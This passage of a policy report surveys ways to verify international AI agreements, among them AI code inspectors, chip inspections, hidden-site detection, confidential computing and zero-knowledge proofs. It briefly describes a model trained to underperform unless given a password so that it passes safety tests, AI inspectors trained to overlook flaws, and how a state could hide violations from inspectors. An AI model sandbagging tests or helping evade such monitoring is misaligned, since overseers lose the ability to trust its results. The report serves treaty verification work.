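The specification is harder to get right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work becomes choosing the specification, the assumptions and the model of the system. In a blog post quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the writer describes running a program 105 million times after it had been proved correct in Lean. He found no memory errors in the program's own code, but he found two bugs that the proof didn't cover. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in underlying software that the proof assumed to be correct.

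An AI treaty adds a further difficulty, because many of its rules concern purpose. Logic can settle whether a program ever reads outside its own memory, but whether the program is for medical research depends partly on what people intend to do. The Prover could use a training program to train a forbidden model even if there were a flawless proof that the program follows the two equations and never crashes. Somebody has to translate the treaty's rule into properties that code can have, and the proof won't cover anything lost in that translation. The journalist Cade Metz makes a similar point about commercial software in *Cyber Defence*. Someone must first set out how an application should behave, and even a verified application can surprise its designers once people use it.

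### AI models as code inspectors

An AI model can search code for anything suspicious without a formal specification. The best recent evidence on how well this works is Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs in four widely used open-source projects, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). These were logic bugs, in which a program runs but breaks a rule it should follow. The researchers gave the model the faulty code and counted a bug as found only if the model produced an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

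Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 when it had only the code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what the code should do, as in formal verification. This suggests that a treaty should give an AI inspector precise rules to check, such as "the update rule must use nothing but gradients", instead of asking it to look for anything wrong.

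The models are quickly getting better at finding bugs. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since the later models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

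Faster progress in inspection also gives the Verifier a reason to keep old evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that the Verifier can examine them again when methods have improved. If the Prover made a Commitment at the time of the run, it couldn't change the code undetected in the meantime. A Prover planning a violation that would take years would have to hide it from future inspectors as well.

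All 21 bugs were ordinary mistakes. A Prover that wants to hide something can choose where to put it, and can test in advance whether any inspector it can run would find it. The same model would therefore probably catch deliberate deception less often than it caught these bugs (15 out of 21).

AI inspectors also raise false alarms. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its most advanced models to find flaws in software. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from the project. He analysed 34 and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic puts the share of genuine findings much higher, at 94.2%, though a researcher at the security company VulnCheck questions how Anthropic counted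 duplicates and withdrawn reports. Human checking has not kept up. By early October, Anthropic had reviewed by hand about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities.

A wrong report that would waste a few hours of an engineer's time at a software company could, under a treaty, lead to an accusation against a state. The simplest protection is to require evidence that doesn't depend on the inspecting model's judgment, as Anthropic's test did. If the inspector reports that a program swaps in a different model for safety questions, it should supply a question that triggers the swap, so that both sides can run it and confirm the result.

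A report of no problems is harder to back up, because no single input can demonstrate that the code is clean. It therefore matters a great deal who supplied the model that inspected the code. If the Prover did, it could have trained the model to overlook certain patterns. If the Verifier did, the Prover may worry that the model will report invented problems or memorise its code. An openly available model that both sides can study avoids some of these suspicions, but the Prover can practise evading it for as long as it likes.

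Each side could instead bring its own AI inspector and compare the reports. If each inspector missed 29% of problems, as the newest model did in Anthropic's test, and their mistakes were independent, the two together would miss about 8%. The real figure would probably be higher, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same things.

The two sides also need to know that the model they chose wrote the report. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, though not that the reply is correct. The operator first makes a Commitment to the model's weights, and anyone can then check a proof in about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The extra computing, about 72 times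 the normal amount per chip, would be impractical for a public chatbot but might be acceptable for an occasional inspection report.

### A decade of source-code review at the Huawei centre

Britain has tried something close to this with human reviewers. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was supplying for British phone and internet networks. The government wanted to manage the risk of relying on that equipment in critical infrastructure.

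Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. The British government had approved the building as a secure site, and Huawei had approved it for storing all of the company's source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair. Every year an outside accounting firm audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

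The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Recruitment was difficult because few people had the necessary skills and could also pass the clearance. One recruit failed it after starting work and had to leave.

The Oversight Board reported that the reviewers had found significant technical problems in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the previous year's problems. It offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. A flaw in code often looks the same whether a careless programmer or a spy put it there, so a reviewer may have to judge intent from other evidence.

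The reviewers also struggled to confirm that they were reading the right code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary code that the machine runs. In 2019 the board could not properly confirm that the source code in Banbury matched the software in Huawei's equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Report*. Identical equipment could also be running different versions in different parts of a network. In principle, Huawei could have submitted a clean version for review and installed another.

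The remedy is a repeatable build, a process that turns the same source code into the same binary every time. Otherwise, small differences in the compiler's version or settings, or even a date stamped into the file, can change the result. Reviewers can then compile the source themselves, hash the result and compare it with a hash of the installed software. The National Cyber Security Centre wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in Britain, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded progress on matching source to binaries, ten years after HCSEC opened, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the government's freedom to choose which products HCSEC analysed.

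An AI agreement could require repeatable builds from the beginning. An Attestation from each chip would then let the Verifier compare the software that the chip loaded with the software that the reviewers read. This shifts some of the trust to the component that checks software at start-up, which can also have flaws. In the same research that produced the 21-bug test, Anthropic found a flaw in Caliptra, an open design for this component. According to Help Net Security, the flaw could have let the component run unverified software. Developers have since repaired it. Formal verification of the binary is another way to avoid the matching problem. Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of compiled programs, so their results don't depend on the source code.

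Slow review would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for telephone equipment, because a developer may change its training code many times during a single run. A review every two years would be useless. Human reviewers would have to concentrate on the few parts that matter most and use programs to check that the rest has stayed the same.

### Short documents and very large ones

Human inspectors are most useful when the material is short and its purpose is in question. An Assessor might read a research plan in an hour, and an experienced Assessor may ask why a weather-forecasting project needs a library of protein sequences. An update rule of 10,000 characters is only a few pages long, so specialists from both sides can read and debate every line. A program can check those pages for forbidden operations after every change without getting tired, but only a person who understands the field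 is likely to notice that a permitted operation makes no sense.

Inspectors cannot read all of a large dataset. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains about 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 250,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Inspectors can still read a random sample. If 1% of the documents are improper, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same formula as for re-execution, and takes about ten hours to read at two minutes per document. If only one document in 10,000 is improper, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000, which would take one reader roughly half a year. A program can scan the whole dataset and select the strangest documents for a person to read, but the person will then see only documents that are unusual by the program's measure.

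Model weights are the hardest to understand by inspection. The model that Anthropic used to test FlashProve has 400 billion of them, and nobody can tell what such a model does by reading the numbers. A program can confirm in moments that two files of weights are identical, or that one matches an earlier Commitment, but it can't determine the model's purpose from the weights either. The Verifier has to run the model and study its behaviour, and even then a test can miss responses to rare triggers.

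## What can inspectors on site establish?

Sensors, network taps and code reviews all depend on facts about the building that somebody has to check in person. A power meter proves little if a second cable feeds the chips, and reviewers can read every line of a program while a different one runs on servers that nobody has shown them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that on-site inspections need no new technology, only the Prover's permission.

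### A visit from arrival to report

No AI agreement yet provides for such a visit, but published proposals cover most of the steps. The Prover first supplies the building's design, a list of its chips and a plan of their connections. The inspectors then walk through the site and look for rooms, doors, ducts and cable routes that are missing from the plans. Harack and colleagues note that arms-control inspectors have well-established methods for this part.

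Inspectors next need to count and identify the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors can match against the declared inventory. Many chips already have a serial number burned into them, but a forger could copy it, so inspectors may also want a mark that is hard to reproduce. One cheap option is glitter in adhesive, which settles in a random pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with a new photograph on the next visit.

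Inspectors can find missing chips by picking a sample of numbers from the list and asking to see those chips, and undeclared chips by picking a sample in the building and looking them up in the list. With either method, 299 checks give a 95% chance of exposing a discrepancy that affects 1% of the chips, as with re-execution.

Inspectors then trace the data cables and power feeds to confirm that no data can bypass the network tap. This is harder than it would have been during the Cold War because electronics are now much smaller. According to Harack and colleagues, the Prover would have to convince the Verifier that no other equipment inside can send signals out, and that nobody could bring such equipment in unnoticed.

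These findings are out of date once someone moves a server, so the inspectors fit seals before they leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, uses seals with unique identifiers on nuclear material and checks them on later visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened it, but it doesn't keep anyone out. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would also install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, and that both sides would monitor the fence and the doors used for equipment. Infrared cameras, acoustic detectors and accelerometers could add further evidence of tampering.

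Repairs would disturb the seals frequently. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Some probably needed only a restart, but technicians in large clusters often have to unplug connectors, clean optical fibres or replace parts. Flying in inspectors for each repair would be impractical. An agreement could keep inspectors at the largest sites permanently, as Wasil and colleagues describe. It could also let technicians work in front of the cameras and have inspectors reseal the servers in batches.

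Some chips need a closer examination than is possible in a server hall. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes taking a random sample of chips to a neutral site, after the Prover has removed sensitive parts such as storage drives. Inspectors there confirm each chip's serial number, which also shows that the Prover has not secretly sold it, then read any activity log and look for signs of tampering. A state with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its built-in security, but most of these attacks cause physical damage that is very hard to hide. Moving the chips may also suit a Prover that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its building.

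The report to the Verifier can then be fairly short. It would give the number of chips, list any identifiers, seals or connections that did not match the Declaration, and record the operator's explanation for each mismatch.

### Why a data centre gives away less than a missile base

Inspectors using only their senses can't tell which workload is running, which makes their visits easier for the Prover to accept. At a weapons site, even the size or shape of an object may be secret. Harack and colleagues think it exceedingly unlikely that such inspectors would learn anything highly sensitive in a data centre. They would see the layout, hardware and connections, which they came to check, though a company might regard some of these as trade secrets.

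Instruments can reveal more than inspectors can see. Readings of a chip's power use taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from the AI model it is running, even when the chip encrypts its work. The site-wide power meter described earlier needs only about two readings a second, which should be much safer. The two sides therefore have to agree on where to install each sensor and how often it takes a reading.

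An inspector on the way to a server hall might pass a weapons workshop, so Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI data centres away from other sensitive sites. They also warn that a state could abuse challenge inspections by demanding access to a site for reasons unrelated to AI.

Inspectors can sometimes confirm, however, that the wiring rules out large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links would prevent the constant exchange of results that such training usually depends on. A chatbot sends and receives only text, so it could run almost normally. Inspectors and cameras could check the arrangement without access to any code. But the slow links would also obstruct legitimate services that handle images or video, and they might no longer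 prevent large-scale training if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

### How many inspectors would it take?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world. Shavit assumed that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, examining every chip once a year would take about 20,000 inspectors, and a site with 10,000 chips would need ten inspectors working full time.

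Sampling needs far fewer people. In 2023, Shavit calculated how many inspectors it would take to enforce a worldwide limit of 10^25 operations per training run, assuming a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Special software on each chip would save a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. A single record from a forbidden run would expose it, and inspectors were to have a 90% chance of finding one within 30 days of the end of the run.

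It covered only runs that reached at least twice the limit, because a record from the first half would show a model that was still legal. The second half of such a run would occupy about 1,300 chips for a month, or one in every 7,800 chips. To have a 90% chance of finding one of them with a record on it, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 randomly chosen chips a month. That is 232,000 a year, which would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

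The number of inspectors needed is proportional to the world's stock of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run. With 20.2 million chips and the other assumptions unchanged, a limit of 10^25 operations would require about 470 inspectors, and a limit of 10^26 about 47.

However, these figures depend on records that today's chips don't keep. Harack and colleagues call the chip features this would require speculative. Without such records, an inspector who happened to pick a chip used in the forbidden run would learn only that it was in the right place and that nobody had tampered with it.

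Harack and colleagues therefore see three feasible uses for inspectors:

- They can check all the hardware in a data centre when it enters the agreement. This is the largest task, but it happens only once per site.
- They can re-inspect small parts of the hardware after the Prover has done maintenance, or when the Verifier demands a challenge inspection.
- They can make random visits, if some checks on the chips' activity are possible only on the spot.

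### Employees as sources

Employees may know what the chips are doing, so an agreement could give inspectors the right to interview them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies between interviews could reveal a violation. They add that better lie detection might help, but governments could abuse it. Regular interviews also give employees a way to reach the Verifier if their government blocks other ways.

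In one protected reporting scheme that Harack and colleagues consider, the Prover names a group of people who are certain to know the relevant facts. Each of them travels regularly to a neutral facility and reports in private whether the Prover is complying. The answer could be just a yes or no, and the facility would combine everyone's answers before either side saw the result. Another version offers whistleblowers and their families a permanent home in a third country.

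Money can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues note that the US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million.

The case for these programmes is that a large secret project needs many participants, including researchers, technicians, electricians and builders, and any of them might talk. If 500 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is more than 99%.

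But a state can reduce both the number of people who know about a violation and the chance that each of them reports it. A technician who replaces faulty chips doesn't need to know which model the chips are training. If only 30 people know, the chance of a report falls to 26%. If those 30 are also ten times less likely to talk, it falls to 3%. The state can choose people for their loyalty, hide the violation from anyone the Verifier may interview, and threaten the families of potential whistleblowers. Such threats can silence everyone at once, so treating each person's decision as independent is too optimistic.

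For these reasons, Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. A specific report could be very valuable because it can tell inspectors where to go. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence of compliance than a specific report is of a violation. Interviews also put more secrets at risk than a walk through a server hall, because the researcher being interviewed may know how the model works.

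### Searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors can visit only places that somebody has identified. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting with the chips instead of the buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and several small sites may be able to work together as one. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give national authorities the sales records of chip manufacturers and distributors for the previous few years. The authorities would compare these records with the declared sites, and international inspectors would check a sample of the records.

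Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the remaining 4.5 million are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however. Epoch AI has identified sites that hold only 15% of the world's chips, although it looked only for large sites.

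Satellites can help find the buildings, mainly because chips need cooling. The table uses H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | Very large cooling plant and power lines | 29 days |
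| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have cooling towers, so a row of towers beside one is suspicious. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that open sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledge that this figure comes from a single analysis.

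Satellite detection is just about good enough for a limit of 10^26 operations. A site too small for satellites to recognise would need years to break the limit alone. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do it in ten months if they worked together efficiently, and even a single small site could feasibly break a lower limit. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

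Electricity records can narrow the search. A data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Between 335 and 1,325 known data centres use more than 10 MW, by one estimate, and most of them may have nothing to do with advanced AI. A data centre that uses 0.1 MW does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Neither method proves what is inside a building, but both produce a list of places to visit. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. They can do this by eye, because a hall of server racks looks nothing like a smelter.

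A more exotic possibility is the seabed, where companies have already tested small data centres in sealed steel capsules. Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could train a large model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. At the rate seen in Meta's run, a cluster of that size would be interrupted almost 50 times a day, and operators of current designs have to lift out a whole capsule to fix anything inside it. A rich state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would take a great deal of money and time.

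Once such a site was running, it would be hard to find. In most open coastal waters, its heat would change the surface temperature less than natural variation does. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz. Underwater microphones might detect this from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the Verifier would probably have to place the microphones in the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so the Verifier would probably need sonar images of the seabed to confirm the source.

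Construction is much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables that a large site needs. Satellites can follow these ships even when they switch off their tracking signals, and can watch the limited number of shipyards able to build the capsules. Repair vessels would probably also reveal the site later. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely hiding places, because technicians and deliveries can reach them without attracting much attention.

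## How can secret models and code be checked without leaking them?

Satellites and inspectors can find a data centre and count its chips, but many proposed rules concern the models inside. A person or a program has to examine the weights, code and data to judge whether a model is safe to release, or whether a training program did what the Declaration states. These are often a company's most valuable secrets. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for its training, and the code may contain years of research. In a military project, even the list of tasks a model can perform may be secret.

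The openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make it less secure, a conflict Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The Verifier also has secrets to protect, such as the questions in a safety test. If the Prover learns them, it can train a model to answer those questions well without changing anything else.

Methods for checking secret models and code range from fully automated checks, where no person sees the material, to inspections where human Assessors explore it with few restrictions. Between the two, Assessors might see only selected parts or summary statistics. The Verifier will usually trust a person more, because a person can follow up something odd and can also use all the automated tests. The Prover has reason to prefer a program, because an operator can erase a computer's memory while both sides watch, whereas an Assessor's memory can't be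 erased.

### Red and green lights for warheads

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on the same problem for decades. If a state agrees to dismantle a warhead, inspectors may want to confirm that a sealed container holds one. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can recognise it through the container wall. But the full measurement could reveal details of the warhead's design.

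An information barrier is a sealed box containing a detector and a small computer, which check a measurement without showing it to anyone. The computer compares the reading with criteria that both sides have agreed, such as whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and then switches on a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

Britain and Norway began working together on such a device in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they reversed their real roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, and British experts played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium.

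The project showed how hard it is for both sides to trust one device. The host must be sure that the box doesn't secretly record or transmit the measurement. The inspectors must be sure that a green light is genuine, even though the host controls the building the box is in. If both sides design the box together, they know what should be in it, but not whether a particular box matches the design. The host is also unlikely to let inspectors take the box away for examination once it has measured a real warhead.

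One remedy is to build several identical boxes. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the others apart. If the host has altered one of ten boxes, the inspectors have a 90% chance of dismantling it.

An information barrier also tests only the agreed criteria. If it checks only for weapons-grade plutonium, a green light does not prove that the object is a warhead, since a plain lump of the metal would also pass.

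AI tests would need far more complicated equipment than an information barrier, whose computer does one short calculation and so can use a very simple processor. An H100, by contrast, has about 80 billion transistors. However, Harack and colleagues note that fairly unsophisticated attackers might be able to alter a simple, old-fashioned chip, while an advanced one is hard even to understand.

### An automated test in a neutral data centre

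Confidential computing could allow secret AI models to be checked without revealing them, as the sealed box does for warheads. Baker and colleagues explain that several parties supply encrypted data, and the chip lets only one program read it, which all the parties have been able to examine. A digital signature then confirms that the result came from that program. Recent Nvidia chips, including the H100, have this feature. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

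Suppose a treaty forbids the release of models that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and the Verifier has 2,000 secret test questions. A check in a Neutral data centre might go as follows:

1. Commitment: when training ends, the Prover sends the Verifier a hash of the finished model.
2. Transfer: before release, the Prover brings an encrypted copy of the model to the centre and the Verifier brings its encrypted questions. Each side keeps its own decryption key for now.
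3. Review: both sides read the test program. It will put the questions to the model, grade the answers and compare the number of dangerous ones with an agreed limit. Each side hashes the version it has approved.
4. Run: the chip loads the program and produces an Attestation that includes the program's hash. If the hash is correct, both sides release their keys to the chip. The program confirms that the model matches the Commitment and then runs the test.
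5. Result: the chip signs a single bit, pass or fail, and both sides receive it.
6. Deletion: the operators erase the memory and cut the power while both sides watch.

The program works on the model itself instead of an indirect trace such as power use, so it can test much more detailed rules, but the two sides have to express each rule as a program. Harack and colleagues add that this method alone can't cover models that use the internet while running, because the connection could carry data in and out. A pass also applies only to the model in the Commitment. The Verifier needs other evidence, such as re-execution of logged answers, that this model is the one in service.

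The chips are another weak point. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the confidential computing and related security features of Intel and its competitor AMD. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) points out that the H100 and H200 chips have no mechanism to keep data in their memory confidential or to ensure that none remains afterwards. Operators therefore have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again, so deletion depends heavily on whoever controls the building.

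Baker and colleagues suggest dividing that control. The Verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers. The Prover would control the space around them, block radio signals with a metal enclosure, watch what appears on the screens and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device. Harack and colleagues prefer a version in which the centre is in a third country and nothing enters or leaves without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the site. Several centres in different countries could repeat the most important tests.

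Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, although some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Their research group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says confidential computing can already handle low-sensitivity material on a limited scale. It expects a scalable system for the most sensitive material to take serious investment and perhaps a few years of intense work.

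### How much can a one-bit verdict give away?

A model with 400 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 6.4 trillion bits. A Verifier that receives a one-bit verdict from each test could never collect it all. Smaller secrets are less safe. If a malicious test program could read a 256-bit encryption key, it could leak the whole key in 256 verdicts.

Even a single pass/fail result can reveal a secret. Harack and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. If the model failed, the Verifier would learn that it could use that pattern to hide its tanks from the model.

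To reduce this risk, the two sides can agree on a maximum number of tests. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the approved program could let the Verifier's tests run the model without reading individual weights. But neither measure would stop the camouflage question, which looks like any other question to the model. The Prover could ask to see all the questions in advance, but it could then train the model to pass the tests.

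A second program could inspect the questions instead and confirm, for instance, that all 2,000 are about weapons of mass destruction. But the Verifier would then want to know what that program does, so somebody would have to check it too. Harack and colleagues compare this to the old political problem of who watches the watchers. They offer some partial answers but don't claim to have solved it.

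In one approach, the Verifier makes a Commitment to its questions before the Prover reveals the program that will inspect them. A Verifier that has slipped in a question about camouflage must either let the program find it or refuse an obviously reasonable check, and both would be embarrassing. However, each inspection program works only once, because the Verifier can prepare for it the next time. Experts from neutral states could also read material that neither side would show the other. In general, Harack and colleagues recommend making the equipment and procedures public, so that outsiders can look for faults, and keeping only the content of the tests secret.

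The Prover's code creates a similar difficulty. A developer could train a model to perform poorly unless the user enters a password, and the model would pass tests it should fail. Inspecting the training code might expose the trick, but the code may be the most sensitive thing the Prover has. Even a program that only reports whether the code uses a certain algorithm would reveal something about the Prover's research to the Verifier, so the Prover must be able to refuse a test. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth, proposing different tests, and say it is unclear where this would end.

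Some secrets may become easier to share over time. An agreement could require developers to publish an algorithm a few years after they register it, when competitors have probably caught up. The earlier Commitment would show that the published code is the code they used.

### Human assessors who can report only yes or no

Some questions can't be written as a program, such as whether a research plan makes sense for its stated purpose. Harack and colleagues describe how an Assessor could examine such material in a Neutral data centre, possibly one with no connection to outside networks. The Prover must approve each piece of access through a voting system built into the confidential computing software. The Assessor studies the permitted parts and sends both sides one bit per judgement. The signal could be as simple as a flag visible from far outside the building.

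A strict one-bit limit gives up part of the advantage of using a person. Good investigators choose each test based on the results of the last one, and they may want to tell colleagues outside which part of a Declaration looks strange. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the Assessor pass on a fixed amount of information beyond the verdict as a compromise, though the Prover could lose more secrets as that amount increases.

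The Assessor could also leak secrets after the inspection ends, so Harack and colleagues consider restrictions of varying severity. A moderate one would ban the Assessor from working for any state or important AI company for some years. An extreme one would require the Assessor to live and work for years at an isolated site that the Prover has checked. They regard the extreme version as unworkable in most cases and would reserve it for disputes that could otherwise end an important agreement.

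The moderate version seems more realistic, since many governments already limit the jobs that former officials may take. But it would be expensive. The Huawei centre in Britain struggled to find people with the right skills who could pass the security clearance. An AI agreement would need people with rare and well-paid skills who would agree to stay out of their profession for years afterwards. The two sides would probably have to pay them for the whole period.

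A ban on employment is much easier to enforce than a ban on talking. Nobody can memorise 400 billion weights, but an expert could remember the idea behind a new algorithm and explain it to someone else in ten minutes. The short documents and pieces of code that suit human Assessors best are also the easiest to remember. Restrictions on later work would therefore reduce the risk without removing it. They only have to last as long as the secret is valuable, which may be just a few years because the field changes so fast. Harack and colleagues suggest giving Assessors the most sensitive work first, so that they can do useful but less sensitive work while their travel restrictions run out.

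### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the Verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else, so it could make both the Assessor and the neutral building unnecessary for some checks.

A common illustration uses two balls that differ only in colour, and a colour-blind Verifier. The Prover claims that the colours differ. The Verifier hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The Prover then has to say whether the Verifier swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the Prover could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the Verifier can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what they are.

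Software turns an AI model's whole computation into a very large set of equations. The Prover makes a Commitment to the weights and to every intermediate result. The Verifier then uses random challenges to test combinations of these numbers, chosen so that a false entry would almost certainly cause a mismatch. The Verifier has to trust only the computer that checks the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that some schemes also need a trusted third party to generate data at the start. Rival states would probably want a scheme without this step.

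The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Proofs about training are even harder to produce because they have to cover every step. The table combines that paper's figure for a system called zkLLM with figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

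| System | Size of model | What the proof covers | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 weights | Training with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | One step of training | 15 minutes |
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion weights | One use of a language model | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | Score on a text of 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

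Proving 100,000 training steps with Kaizen would take almost three years at 15 minutes a step, even for a model far smaller than any current chatbot. Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving only how well the finished model performs. The Prover first makes a Commitment to the model. The auditor then chooses the test texts, so the Prover can't adapt the model to them. The Prover runs the model on the texts and proves that the score is correct, and the auditor can check the proof in less than half a second.

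A safety test with 10,000 texts of this length would take about 15 days at 131 seconds each, or less than four hours if 100 chips shared the work. This would be practical for a treaty that tests a few important models a year. However, Liang and colleagues added up the times of separate operations, measured on artificial data, and did not time a complete audit of a real model. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

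The proof protects the Prover's weights but not the model's architecture, which the auditor has to know and a military developer may want to hide. The Prover sees the test texts, so the Verifier needs fresh ones for every model. The proof also does not show how the Prover trained the model or what data it used, so it could not enforce a limit on training.

Other researchers are working on speed and scale. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proving each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework designed for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Its proofs stay the same size and take the same time to check, however large the model is.

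Anchuri and colleagues cut the time to milliseconds by checking only a few randomly chosen paths through the model. Their method is good at detecting a substituted model, but it is not zero-knowledge, because the Prover has to reveal some of the model's internal values. It might still be useful inside a Neutral data centre, where only the approved program would have access to those values.

### An AI model as the only reader

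Zero-knowledge proofs need a precise mathematical statement, and nobody can write an equation for "this project is for medical research". Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google, propose having an AI model that both parties trust assess such claims. Their simplest example is two people who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, its exact instructions and the only two answers it may give, "first" or "second". Both enter their figures, and the system blocks any other output.

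In an arms-control version, the model might read a secret research plan and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Like an Assessor, it could handle ordinary language and unexpected content, but it would retain nothing afterwards. Baker and colleagues add that an AI auditor could design new tests based on what it finds, although in 2025 they thought it unclear when such systems would be reliable enough.

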